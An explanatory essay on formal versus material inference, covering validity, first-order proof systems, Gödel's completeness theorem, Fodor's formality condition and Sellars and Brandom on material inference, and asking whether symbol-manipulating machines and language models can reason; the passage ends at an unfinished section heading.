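# Inference by form and inference by content, and whether machines can reason

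## What it means to infer by form or by content

Inference is moving from premises to a conclusion. Someone who knows that a shop closes at five, and sees that it is now six, infers that the shop is shut. Sometimes words such as "or", "not" and "all", and the way they join the rest of the sentence, guarantee the conclusion whatever the other words mean. At other times the conclusion depends on what the other words mean. Philosophers of logic use this contrast between form and content to distinguish logic from other subjects. It also matters in the philosophy of mind, because a computer follows rules about the form of symbols, and philosophers disagree about whether anything that works that way can reason.

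Three short arguments bring out the contrast. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, uses them to explain the views of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which he then disputes:

- Fred is an elephant, so Fred is an elephant or an aardvark.
- Fred is an elephant, so Fred is an animal.
- Fred is an elephant, so Fred is a smoker.

A reader who doesn't know what an aardvark is can still tell that the aardvark argument is good. The animal argument is also good, but only because elephants are animals. The smoker argument is bad, even though it has exactly the same construction as the animal argument. Both apply a noun to a name and then a different noun to the same name, so a reader who knew only the construction could not tell which argument was good.

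### Arguments, inferences and symbols

An argument is a set of sentences or propositions, some of them premises and one a conclusion, and it can exist without anyone thinking about it. An inference is something a reasoner does at a particular time. Logicians blur this difference when they speak of "rules of inference", and Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, objects to the phrase. He holds that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which can mean removing them as well as adding them. Modus ponens is the principle that "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q". It has no exceptions, but it is not about belief, so someone who believes both premises need not go on to believe q. Suppose Mary believes that Fred is an elephant, and that if Fred is an elephant then Fred weighs more than a cat. If she then finds Fred asleep in a teacup, she would do better to give up her belief that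 he is an elephant than to conclude that he weighs more than a cat.

Harman's other reason is that drawing every conclusion that follows would clutter the mind. "Fred is an elephant" implies that Fred is an elephant or an aardvark, that he is an elephant or a prime number, and endlessly many similar claims. A mind with finite room has no reason to store these. So an argument can be good even if nobody should bother to make the corresponding inference. People can also make inferences that correspond to bad arguments, such as inferring from the same premise that Fred smokes.

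The sentences in an argument consist of symbols, and one can describe a symbol at three levels. The first is its physical shape, which Kuczynski calls its morphology. This is the ink pattern, sound or voltage that realises the symbol. The sentence "I am tired" can be ink on paper, a noise, a series of hand movements or a column of smoke signals, and these have almost nothing physical in common. Conversely, a mark shaped like an English sentence could be a different sentence in another language.

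Syntax is the grammatical category and structure of a symbol or sentence within a language. In English, "Fred" is a name, "is an elephant" is a predicate, and "or" joins two expressions into a longer one. The aardvark sentence has the same syntax in speech as in print, although its shape is different.

Semantics covers what symbols mean, what they refer to, and what makes sentences true or false. "Animal" and "smoker" are both nouns, so they are alike in syntax, but they differ in semantics, which is why swapping one for the other turns a good argument into a bad one. Writers disagree about how closely the three levels are connected. Kuczynski quotes Fodor as writing that "to all intents and purposes, syntax reduces to shape". Kuczynski himself holds that syntax is an aspect of semantics, and he bases his case against treating computation as inference on that view.

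### Formal validity

An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The premises need not actually be true, so the aardvark argument remains valid even if Fred is really a horse. Formal validity is stricter. It requires that the argument stay valid whatever words replace its non-logical words, as long as every occurrence of a word gets the same substitute. The non-logical words are all those other than "or", "and", "not", "if", "all", "some" and a few like them.

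In logic, an "or" sentence is true if at least one of its parts is true. Replacing "Fred" with "Paris", "elephant" with "capital" and "aardvark" with "fish" turns the aardvark argument into "Paris is a capital, so Paris is a capital or a fish". This is odd but valid, and no other replacement gives the argument a true premise and a false conclusion. Replacing "animal" with "smoker" turns the animal argument into the smoker argument, which has a true premise and a false conclusion if Fred is an elephant that does not smoke. This counterexample shows that the animal argument, though valid, is not formally valid. *What Does It Mean to Say That Logic Is Formal?* (MacFarlane, 2000) traces this method to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski held that any account of logical consequence must require arguments to pass this test.

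Many logicians would not call the animal argument valid, because they keep the word for arguments that are good by form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* discusses a similar case: Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin. Anyone who understands the family words can see that the conclusion follows, but many have denied that the argument is deductively valid. Smiley (1998), in *Consequence, conceptions of*, reports that Aristotle and the Stoic Chrysippus already disagreed about this. Both thought consequence was necessary, but only Aristotle thought it was formal. Here "valid" has the wider sense, and "formally valid" the narrower one. Some good arguments are not valid even in the wider sense, because their premises only make the conclusion likely. For example, if every swan observed so far has been white, that is some reason to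 think the next one will be white, but it does not guarantee it.

The replacement test can classify an argument only after someone has settled which words are logical, and the test cannot settle that itself. The cousin argument, "x is y's mother's brother's son, therefore x is y's cousin", is good whichever people x and y are, and "x is an elephant, so x is an animal" is good for every x. Both pass the test if only the names may change and the other words stay fixed. MacFarlane makes the same point with "this substance turns litmus paper red, therefore it is an acid", which also counts as formal if one holds the chemical words fixed.

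Definitions can also make it hard to tell the two kinds of inference apart. In *Formal and Material Inference*, the philosopher David Corfield (2020) considers the step from "the house is empty" to "Jane is not in the house", which other writers had offered as a typical inference from content. But if "the house is empty" is shorthand for "no people are in the house", and Jane is a person, writing the shorthand out in full gives an ordinary syllogism. Corfield doubts that such a small rewording could change the kind of inference. The verdicts on Fred still hold as long as the list of logical words is the usual one and nobody has defined an elephant as a kind of animal.

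### Several meanings of "formal"

The word "formal" has had other meanings besides survival under replacement, and people arguing about machines tend to switch between them. MacFarlane begins with three fairly clear ones. A rule is formal in the syntactic sense if it refers only to the symbols and not to what they mean. The logician Kurt Gödel described his rules of inference this way, and added that a machine or a person ignorant of mathematics could apply them. An argument is formal in the schematic sense if it fits a pattern whose instances are all good, which is the idea behind the replacement test. In the grammatical sense, logic is formal because the logical properties of sentences depend only on their grammatical structure.

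MacFarlane calls these senses decoys, because none of them picks out what is special about logic. One can write purely syntactic rules for geometry or economics too. When philosophers have wanted "formal" to distinguish logic from everything else, he finds, they have meant one of three more ambitious things:

- Logic supplies norms that bind all thought, whatever the thought is about. MacFarlane compares the rules of chess, which bind every player, with advice on how to play an endgame, which applies only in certain positions.
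- Logic is indifferent to which particular objects are in question. Swap the objects in a domain around in any way and "is identical to" still holds of the same pairs, while "is the mother of" generally does not.
- Logic abstracts entirely from the semantic content of thoughts.

Kant thought that logic could bind all thought only if it abstracted from content. Frege, the main founder of modern logic, agreed that logic binds all thought but denied that it lacks content of its own. So for Frege, an argument can belong to logic without being empty of meaning. *The Different Ways in which Logic is (said to be) Formal* (2011) distinguishes eight senses of "formal", some concerning forms and others rules.

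The question about machines requires keeping the syntactic and schematic senses of "formal" apart. MacFarlane notes that rules that mention only symbols can license inferences from content as well as formally valid ones. One such rule is "Given a line that ends in the marks *is an elephant*, write the line again with the marks *is an animal* in their place." The rule refers only to marks, so it is syntactically as formal as any of Gödel's, but it yields the animal argument, which is not formally valid.

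### Three questions behind one word

Someone who says that a piece of reasoning is "non-syntactic" could therefore be answering any of three questions.

- What makes the argument good? It may be the pattern of the logical words, or it may be the meaning of the others.
- What drives the process that arrives at the conclusion? It may respond only to the shape or syntax of symbols, or it may draw on knowledge of the subject.
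- What does the reasoner grasp? The reasoner may understand the premises and see that they support the conclusion, or understand only part of this, or nothing.

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Suppose a zoo tells its keepers to double-lock the pen of any animal that is an elephant or an aardvark. Nadia, a keeper, knows that Fred is an elephant. She pictures an elephant, goes through what she knows about the two species, concludes that Fred is certainly one or the other, and fetches the second lock. Her argument is formally valid, so its validity does not depend on any facts about elephants, but she reached her conclusion by thinking about such facts. A logic student who had never seen either animal could have reached the same conclusion by applying a rule for "or".

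Suppose the zoo's computer holds the elephant rule given above. It receives the line "Fred is an elephant" and prints "Fred is an animal". The argument is good because of what "elephant" and "animal" mean, but the process that produced it operated on marks throughout. The programmer knew that elephants are animals and wrote the rule accordingly. Had the programmer typed "smoker" instead of "animal", the computer would have printed "Fred is a smoker" by the same kind of process. Neither the quality of the argument nor a description of the process is enough to establish whether the computer grasps anything. That also requires a view about what it is to grasp a premise.

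### The claim about machines

These distinctions help to test the claim that a system which manipulates symbols by their form cannot literally reason, and can at most simulate reasoning by producing the sentences a reasoner would have produced. The claim bears on people as well as computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes an account on which human reasoning responds only to the syntax of mental symbols, even though those symbols also have meanings. Fodor was the best-known defender of this view. According to Kuczynski, the view is attractive because it explains how a brain governed by physics can think rationally, since engineers can build a device in which the symbols "P" and "if P then Q" cause the symbol "Q" to appear, so that its physical processes conform to logic. If symbol manipulation cannot be reasoning, then either people do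 not reason or Fodor's account of how they do it is mistaken.

The philosopher John Searle gave the claim a very short defence. Programs have a purely formal or syntactic definition, and minds have content intrinsically, so a program by itself cannot constitute a mind. To get from there to a conclusion about inference in particular takes a longer chain, with four premises:

1. To infer is to reach a conclusion because one recognises that the premises support it.
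2. Nobody can recognise that support without understanding at least part of what the premises mean.
3. The system in question responds only to the form of its symbols.
4. Responding to the form of symbols, in however complicated a way, does not amount to understanding them.

The reason for the first premise is that beliefs can cause other beliefs in many ways. Kuczynski describes a person whose beliefs in P and in "if P then Q" cause them to believe Q. On the view he is voicing, this is an inference only if the person comes to believe Q by recognising that the other two beliefs bear on it.

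Kuczynski applies the second premise to formal arguments as well as to those like the animal argument, which depend on the content of their nouns. He therefore claims that machines cannot carry out even formal inferences. He imagines a language just like English except that "or" means *and*, and "and" means *or*. In that language, the words of the aardvark argument mean that Fred, being an elephant, is both an elephant and an aardvark. So even for this argument, he argues, a reasoner must know what "or" means to know that the argument is good.

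The third premise leaves unclear whether "form" means shape or syntax, and it needs restating for language models, the neural networks trained on text to predict the next word or word-part. These models do not look up rules as the zoo's computer does. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that they only appear to reason. In their example, a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely continuation, given its training text. They say it can offer plausible explanations in the same way, without grounding them in truth, semantics or understanding. In this version of the claim, "form" means statistical patterns among words, not the shape of a mark or the syntax of a sentence.

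*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) challenges the first premise. It treats reasoning in these models as only inference under uncertainty, and recommends studying measurable properties of that inference. A reader who accepts this use of the word will not require an act of recognition before granting that a model infers. The fourth premise is also disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether a model that can draw an inference understands what it reads and writes.

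## How rules about symbols can preserve truth

The zoo's computer printed a truth about Fred only because its programmer had chosen a rule that fits what the words mean. Logicians look for rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the symbols stand for, and they have found some that refer only to marks. A system with three such rules shows how they work.

### A small formal system

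Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, compares a formal system to a game. To define one, somebody has to specify the tokens, the starting position and the permitted moves. In this system the tokens are sentences, and the marks that make them up are the names *a* and *b*, the predicate letters P, Q and R, the letter *x*, brackets, and the signs ∨, → and ∀. None of these stands for anything yet. Three clauses settle which strings of marks are well-formed sentences:

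1. A predicate letter followed by a name is a sentence, for example P*a*.
2. If S and T are sentences, so are (S ∨ T) and (S → T).
3. Take any sentence without ∀, put *x* in place of one of its names throughout, and write ∀*x* in front. The result is a sentence.

There are also three rules of inference:

- Addition: from S, write (S ∨ T), where T is any sentence.
- Instantiation: from a line that begins with ∀*x*, delete the ∀*x* and put the same name in place of every remaining *x*.
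- Detachment, the logicians' modus ponens: from (S → T) and S, write T.

Suppose the starting position consists of two sentences, and the aim is to reach R*a*.

| Line | Sentence | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P*a* | premise |
| 2 | ∀*x*((P*x* ∨ Q*x*) → R*x*) | premise |
| 3 | (P*a* ∨ Q*a*) | line 1, addition |
| 4 | ((P*a* ∨ Q*a*) → R*a*) | line 2, instantiation |
| 5 | R*a* | lines 3 and 4, detachment |

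To produce line 3, a machine writes an opening bracket, copies line 1, and adds ∨, Q*a* and a closing bracket. For line 4, it deletes ∀*x* from the front of line 2 and changes the three remaining *x*'s to *a*. For line 5, it strips the outer brackets from line 4 and finds the arrow, which is outside any remaining brackets. It compares the seven marks to the left of the arrow with the seven marks of line 3, one by one. They all match, so it writes down the marks to the right of the arrow, R*a*.

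The machine has to tell one type of mark from another, but it doesn't matter what the marks are made of or look like. Haugeland illustrates this with peg solitaire, in which a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg that was jumped. He then describes a game with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each bearing a letter and a numeral. A player moves each of three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, to the other basket. The move is legal only if the middle domino and one other are in the first basket and the third is in the second. The two games look nothing alike, but laying the dominoes out in the pattern of the solitaire board shows that they are the same game. A domino in the first basket corresponds to a peg in its hole, and switching D2, D3 and D4 corresponds to jumping one peg over the next. In the same way, a machine could carry out the derivation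 of R*a* with voltages instead of ink.

### Giving the marks a meaning

An interpretation specifies a collection of individuals, which of them each name refers to, and which of them each predicate letter is true of. Let the individuals be the animals in the zoo, let *a* refer to Fred, and let P mean "is an elephant", Q "is an aardvark" and R "needs a double lock". The signs ∨, → and ∀ mean the same in every interpretation. A sentence (S ∨ T) means "S or T". A sentence (S → T) is false if S is true and T is false, and true in every other case. A sentence that begins with ∀*x* is true if what follows holds of every individual.

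The premises now mean that Fred is an elephant, and that every animal that is an elephant or an aardvark needs a double lock. Line 3 means that Fred is an elephant or an aardvark. Line 4 means that if he is either, he needs a double lock, and line 5 means that he needs a double lock. Nadia, the keeper, went to fetch the second lock because of this argument.

If the premises of a derivation are true, so is every other line. Addition cannot lead from a truth to a falsehood, because an "or" sentence is true if one of its parts is true. Instantiation cannot either, because what holds of every individual holds of the one the name refers to. Nor can detachment, because if S were true and T false, (S → T) would be false, and the rule would not have started from two true sentences. Now suppose a derivation from true premises contained a false line. The first false line would not be a premise, so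 one of the rules must have produced it from earlier lines, all of them true. None of the rules can do that, so every line is true, however long the derivation.

The same five lines work for subjects other than elephants. Let the individuals be whole numbers, let *a* be 12, and let P, Q and R mean "is divisible by 4", "is divisible by 6" and "is even". The lines then prove that 12 is even.

A rule can be just as formal as these three and still fail to preserve truth. A machine could apply detachment in reverse, writing S from (S → T) and T, as easily as it applies the original. But if Fred is really an aardvark, "Fred needs a double lock" and "If Fred is an elephant, he needs a double lock" are both true, and the reversed rule yields the false conclusion that he is an elephant. Someone has to consider what → means to find out that detachment preserves truth and the reversed rule does not,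 but only once, when choosing the rules. After that, a machine can apply them indefinitely without anyone consulting the meanings again.

### Soundness, completeness and Gödel's theorem

In this kind of logic an argument is valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. This is the replacement test for formal validity again, except that the logician varies what the letters stand for instead of swapping words. A proof system is sound if it proves a conclusion from premises only when the argument is valid. It is complete if it can prove the conclusion whenever the argument is valid, which means that there are "enough deductions", as Shapiro and Kouri Kissel put it in *Classical First-Order Logic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, the arguments one can derive in a system with both properties are exactly the valid ones.

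The three-rule system is sound but not complete. The argument from (P*a* ∨ Q*a*) to (Q*a* ∨ P*a*) is valid, but addition can only attach new material on the right, and the other two rules don't apply. Standard systems add rules that fill this gap, along with rules for "not", "and" and "some" and a way to write relations such as "is taller than". The result is first-order logic, which can generalise about individuals, as in "every animal", but not about properties, as in "every property that Fred has".

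Kurt Gödel proved that such rules are enough for first-order logic. This was the main theorem of his 1929 dissertation, which he published in 1930, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, states the theorem as "every valid first order formula is provable". The theorem also covers arguments because, as Saario-Ramsay (2024) notes in *Can Computers Reason Like Medievals?*, an argument is valid exactly when the formula "if all the premises, then the conclusion" is valid.

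This is surprising because validity is a claim about every possible interpretation. There are infinitely many interpretations, some with infinitely many individuals, so nobody could check them one at a time. A proof is a finite list of marks, yet Gödel showed that one exists whenever no interpretation provides a counterexample. He did not show that every truth has a proof. Logic cannot prove "Fred is an elephant" without premises, even if it is true. The incompleteness theorems Gödel published in 1931 concern truths of arithmetic.

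### Searching for a proof

Completeness gives a machine a way to find a proof of any valid first-order argument. The machine can generate every finite string of marks, shortest first, and check in a finite number of steps whether each one is a derivation of the conclusion from the premises. If the argument is valid, one of the strings is a proof, and the machine will eventually reach it. If the argument is invalid, soundness guarantees that no proof exists, so the machine searches forever. Logicians call first-order validity semi-decidable because such a procedure will confirm any valid argument but may never reject an invalid one.

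We could try to repair this by running a second machine that looks for counterexamples, first among all the interpretations with one individual, then among those with two, and so on. This exposes many invalid arguments, but not all. For example, an argument might have three premises: nothing is bigger than itself; if one thing is bigger than a second, and the second is bigger than a third, then the first is bigger than the third; and for everything there is something bigger. It does not follow that Fred is an elephant. But no finite collection makes all three premises true, because a chain of ever bigger things would have to come back to one of its earlier members, which would then be bigger than itself. The whole numbers make the premises true, but there are infinitely many of them, and the second machine checks only finite collections.

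A cleverer program could recognise that particular case. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether some procedure could handle every case, a question known as the Decision Problem. Such a procedure exists for arguments that depend only on how "or", "if" and "not" join whole sentences. A machine can list every combination of true and false for the basic sentences and look for one that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For full first-order logic, Saario-Ramsay recounts, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. So nobody can calculate in general how long to let the search run before giving up. If they could, the machine could stop at that point and report that the argument was invalid, which would be a decision procedure.

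Even when a proof exists, the rules do not determine which steps lead to it. After line 1 of the derivation about Fred, addition also permits (P*a* ∨ P*a*), (P*a* ∨ R*b*) and infinitely many other lines, none of which helps. Haugeland calls choosing among permitted moves the control problem. A chess player typically has 30 or 35 legal moves, and he estimates that looking five full moves ahead would mean considering about a quadrillion combinations. Programs therefore rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. A program can follow its heuristics correctly and still lose the game. Similarly, a machine that follows sound rules cannot prove a falsehood from true premises, but it can waste time proving useless truths.

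### Semantic engines

Haugeland thought these results removed an old obstacle to a science of the mind. Applying the rules of reason correctly seems to depend on what thoughts mean, which suggests that something in the head must understand the thoughts to apply the rules. That inner reader's own thinking would then need to be explained. A machine that proves theorems has no inner reader. Given true axioms and rules that preserve truth, Haugeland writes, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "semantic engine" for an automatic formal system with an interpretation under which this happens.

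Finding the interpretation can be hard. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as 84−1×5=, which is gibberish if the signs have their usual meanings. The strings could be in a code, in which each of the fifteen digits and signs stands for one of the fifteen and no two stand for the same one. There are over a trillion such codes. One turns the string into the false equation 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9. Another turns it into 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and makes the machine's other outputs true as well. Haugeland takes the rarity of such a code as evidence that it reflects a real relation between the marks and the numbers.

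Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, breaks the idea into two links. The first is between meaning and syntax. In some subjects, logicians can find rules about marks that permit exactly the steps the meanings justify. The second is between syntax and causes, and it comes from Turing's 1936 design for a machine whose next action depends on the symbol it is scanning. Whether machines respond to syntax at all, or only to physical shape, is disputed. Horst's example is a program that takes the binary numerals in two storage locations and writes a third numeral elsewhere. If the first two are 10 and 11, the third is 101. The patterns of digits cause this result, and the numbers two and three play no causal part, yet 101 stands for their sum. Together, these links allow a physical device to go through a series of states that makes sense as reasoning, although every step has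 an ordinary physical cause.

### Fodor's formality condition

Fodor argued for treating the mind as a device of this sort in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design* (1981). On Fodor's view, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, a symbol in the mind whose content is what one believes. His formality condition holds that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of these representations. He calls a property formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property. He admits that this definition is imprecise, since nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, and he resorts to the metaphor that formal operations apply to the "shapes" of representations.

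Fodor's example is a machine that answers questions about baseball. When someone asks which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer can take this as a statement about Roberts, but Fodor writes that the machine has no access to that interpretation and that its computations would run the same way without it. He thinks the same is true of mental processes, although he thinks that people, unlike the machine, really do think about Roberts. He suspects that their ability to do so depends on how they and Roberts are causally situated in the world, which a theory of mental processes leaves out.

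If the condition is true, a difference in what people think can affect what they do only if their thoughts also differ in form. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Fodor points out that a person who represents her as "Jocasta" will court her, while one who represents her as "my Mum" will behave very differently. Both representations refer to the same woman, so their reference cannot explain the difference in behaviour, but their forms can. He concedes that form does not mirror content perfectly. Sam and Misha may each think "I'm ill" using the same mental symbol, and one may be right and the other wrong.

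Logicians have proved that certain rules about marks are sound and complete for first-order arguments, and engineers have built machines that follow such rules. The claim that thinking consists of such processes is a hypothesis about minds, and logic does not prove that the mind satisfies the formality condition. Fodor says that his arguments for the hypothesis are largely "nondemonstrative" and rest on an assumption, possibly false, that psychological theories of the kind then under development could in principle be perfected. Horst adds that formalisation has succeeded only in limited domains, such as geometry and chess.

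Haugeland also recognised that a system can preserve truth without being intelligent. If someone asks what the capital of Illinois is, "It is Chicago" is false, but it makes more sense as a reply than a true remark about arithmetic. Sensible conversation requires rules that preserve something other than truth. Haugeland had only a joking name for this, "nonasininity-preservation", and no soundness theorem covers it. He describes cognitive science as a bet that everyday intelligence is nevertheless the same sort of thing as skill at formal games, only more complicated.

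### Adding the missing premise

The argument from "Fred is an elephant" to "Fred is an animal" is not formally valid, so it has no proof in first-order logic. The usual remedy is to add the premise that all elephants are animals, ∀*x*(P*x* → A*x*), where A stands for "is an animal". Instantiation gives (P*a* → A*a*), and detachment with P*a* gives A*a*. The zoo's computer reached the same conclusion with a special rule, but that rule preserves truth only if its words mean what they do in English. Detachment preserves truth under every interpretation, so the repaired argument relies on the added premise, not on a rule, for the information that elephants are animals.

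This remedy is almost too easy. Saario-Ramsay points out that one can make any argument formally valid by adding "if the premise is true, then the conclusion is true". Add "if Fred is an elephant, then Fred is a smoker", and the smoker argument goes through as well. So the added premise has to be one that the meanings of the words make true, and somebody has to recognise that it is. If the user types it in, the user has done the interesting part of the work. If the machine is to supply it, the machine needs a way to tell that elephants have to be animals but don't have to be smokers, and the rules of logic do not provide one. (Wilfrid Sellars had a different objection, that the original inference was good without the extra premise.)

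One could instead give the machine a dictionary. In Saario-Ramsay's example, a bachelor is an unmarried man, a man is a male human and a human is a rational animal. A machine can then replace each word with its definition, which turns "Plato is a bachelor, so Plato is rational" into an argument that is valid by form. But many inferences from content do not rest on definitions. If Daffy is black, Daffy is not white, although neither colour word is defined in terms of the other. In 1952 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed handling such cases with meaning postulates, which are general statements such as "nothing is both black and white". Somebody has to write all the postulates, but they then belong to the system permanently and do not have to be added to each argument.

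Some meanings also cannot be fully expressed in first-order logic. Saario-Ramsay's example is "ancestor". Ada is an ancestor of Chris if a chain of parents, with any finite number of links, leads from her to Chris. First-order sentences can describe a chain of two links, or of ten, but no collection of them expresses exactly "some finite number of links". Higher-order logic can express it, because it can generalise about properties as well as individuals. But even second-order logic, on its standard interpretation, has no complete proof system. A designer who moves to a richer language to capture the meaning of "ancestor" therefore gives up Gödel's guarantee that every valid argument has a proof for the machine to find.

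## Inferences that are good because of what the words mean

Adding a premise makes the argument from "Fred is an elephant" to "Fred is an animal" formally valid. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought the inference was good already. In "Inference and Meaning" (1953) he defended material inferences, which are good because of the meaning of their non-logical words. Robert Brandom later built a whole theory of meaning on them in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Typical examples concern direction, colour and weather:

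- Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, so Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh.
- This ball is scarlet, so it is coloured.
- There is lightning now, so there will be thunder soon.
- It is raining, so the streets will be wet.

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom writes that accepting inferences like these is part of mastering the concepts in them and takes no specifically logical skill. He compares a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as a reason to accept "That's coloured". Brandom takes from Sellars the view that understanding "red" means knowing in practice what follows from calling something red and what would justify doing so, which implies that nobody can have only one concept.

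The four examples are not equally secure. If Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, Princeton has to be east of Pittsburgh. But lightning can be too far away for anyone to hear the thunder, and a street with a roof can stay dry in the rain. The premises of the weather arguments only make their conclusions likely, so these arguments are not valid even in the wide sense that covers the elephant argument.

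### The suppressed premise

The standard reply to Sellars is that all four arguments are enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. Someone who says "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" presumably believes that if it is raining, the streets will be wet. Once the speaker states that belief, the conclusion follows by detachment, whatever "raining" and "wet" mean. On this view, every supposedly material inference is an abbreviated formal one.

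Carnap's meaning postulates are a more careful version of the same idea. Write W*ab* for "*a* is west of *b*" and E*ba* for "*b* is east of *a*". Logic alone does not connect W with E, so W could mean "is larger than" and E could mean "is older than". The step from W*ab* to E*ba* fails under that interpretation, because the larger of two things need not be the younger. The postulate ∀*x*∀*y*(W*xy* → E*yx*) excludes it. An argument now counts as good if its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes both the postulates and its premises true. Carnap thought that the designer of a language chooses such postulates and does not have to discover them. That works for direction and colour, but the rain argument depends on a fact about what rain does to streets, so it needs an ordinary factual premise. Carnap's method therefore separates examples that Sellars grouped together.

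Sellars called the enthymeme view a "received dogma" and listed six possible views of material rules. He held that these rules are as essential to meaning as the rules of logic. At the other extreme, trains of thought that seem to follow material rules are only associations that imitate inference, "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". On that view, a person who sees rain and thinks of wet streets does so only out of habit. Floridi and colleagues make a similar charge against language models.

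Sellars defended his view with sentences such as "If it had rained, the streets would have been wet." The rules of logic do not support this sentence, and neither does a generalisation that just happens to be true. If every animal in the zoo is asleep this afternoon, it does not follow that a tiger would have been asleep if it had been there. Sellars thought that sentences about what would have happened express material rules of inference, so a language without such rules could not contain them.

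Brandom also questions what we gain by positing a hidden premise. A child might expect wet streets when it rains, and object when someone infers wet streets from sunshine, before learning to use the word "if". The defender of hidden premises has to credit this child with an implicit belief in a conditional and an implicit grasp of detachment. The only evidence for either is the child's observable ability to tell good inferences from bad ones.

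He also thinks that demanding hidden premises leads to the regress Lewis Carroll described in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If every step requires a conditional that licenses it, then the step from the enlarged set of premises requires another conditional, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without adding anything. This is right, but it does not settle the dispute, because a defender of hidden premises can accept detachment without a further premise and still say that rules about rain belong among the premises.

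### What the two sides disagree about

Sellars and his opponents, whom Brandom calls formalists, accept the same argument about Pittsburgh but disagree about why it is good. Formalists think it is good because a certain conditional is true and detachment is valid. Brandom thinks the inference is already good and the conditional lets people say that it is.

Brandom's main reason for this order is that the replacement test defines formal goodness in terms of material goodness. An inference passes if it is materially good and no replacement of the words that may vary makes it materially bad. The words held fixed are usually logical ones, but if they are theological, the test picks out inferences that are good by their theological form. In either case, someone must already be able to tell which of the substituted inferences are materially good. Brandom says material goodness cannot be defined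 in terms of formal goodness.

A formalist might list all the true conditionals and define an inference as materially good if it is formally valid once they are added. The definition works if the list is right. But accepting "if it is scarlet, it is coloured" is so close to accepting the inference from "scarlet" to "coloured" that it is hard to see how anyone could compile the list without already judging such inferences. The formalist can answer that we judge the conditional by looking at the world, and that this is why the inference is trustworthy.

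Brandom reads the young Gottlob Frege as supporting his view. In 1879 Frege wrote that "the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" has the same conceptual content as its passive version, because the same conclusions follow from each when combined with the same other premises. The philosopher John McDowell, in *Motivating inferentialism*, rejects this reading of Frege. He also suspects that Brandom makes his own theory attractive by contrasting it with a straw-man version of the view that meaning starts with representation. McDowell thinks this matters because Brandom offers a programme more than a finished theory, so much depends on the reasons for pursuing it.

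*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) discusses a more specific difficulty, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised in 1991. Suppose people who learn that an animal is a brown cow generally infer that it is dangerous. If the inferences people accept determine what their words mean, being dangerous seems to be part of the meaning of "brown cow". Yet neither "brown" nor "cow" contributes that meaning, and whether brown cows are dangerous is a factual question about cows. The rain example has the same problem. An inferentialist can reply, following W. V. Quine, that nobody has found a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. That reply defends grouping the rain example with the direction example, but it makes "good because of what the words mean" a looser description than it first appears.

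Corfield, who doubted that rewording "the house is empty" could change the kind of inference, also doubts that colour examples are material. He works in dependent type theory, a richer logic in which every object belongs to a type. It has a general rule that anything related to a particular item of a type is related in the same way to some item of that type. A ball that has the colour red therefore has a colour, and a parent of Jill is a parent. Corfield accepts, however, that nobody will dispute the rain example. Richard Williamson replied that knowledge of content is still needed, only at a different point, because someone has to decide what the basic types stand for and which things belong to them, which the formal system cannot do.

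### How a new premise can spoil an inference

In the logic of the previous section, a valid argument stays valid when a premise is added. An extra premise can only narrow the set of interpretations that make all the premises true, so it cannot create a counterexample. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The inference from west to east is also monotonic, since no further information about Pittsburgh can undo the conclusion that Princeton is to the east.

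Most everyday inferences lack it. Brandom uses the example of a match in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). Each row of the table includes all the information in the rows above it.

| New information | What to conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Someone strikes a dry, well-made match | It will light |
| The match is in a very strong electromagnetic field | It will not light |
| The match is in a Faraday cage, which screens out such fields | It will light |
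| The room contains no oxygen | It will not light |

The conclusion in each row is reasonable given what one knows at that point, so expecting the match to light in the first row was not bad reasoning. More rows could be added.

This makes the suppressed premise hard to state correctly. "Whenever someone strikes a dry, well-made match, it lights" is false, as the second row shows. A defender could add exceptions for fields and missing oxygen, but those exceptions would need their own exceptions, without end. A defender could also add "other things being equal". Brandom takes this phrase as an admission that further information could defeat the inference. He does not think it completes the premise, because nobody can say in full which things have to be equal.

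Probability offers a better alternative. A struck match might have a 95 per cent chance of lighting, and a struck match in a strong field a 1 per cent chance, without inconsistency. Probability theory has formal rules and allows new evidence to reverse a conclusion. It also allows degrees of support, which a plain distinction between good and bad inferences does not. But the rules do not supply these two probabilities, which have to come from knowledge of matches.

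### Building logic on top

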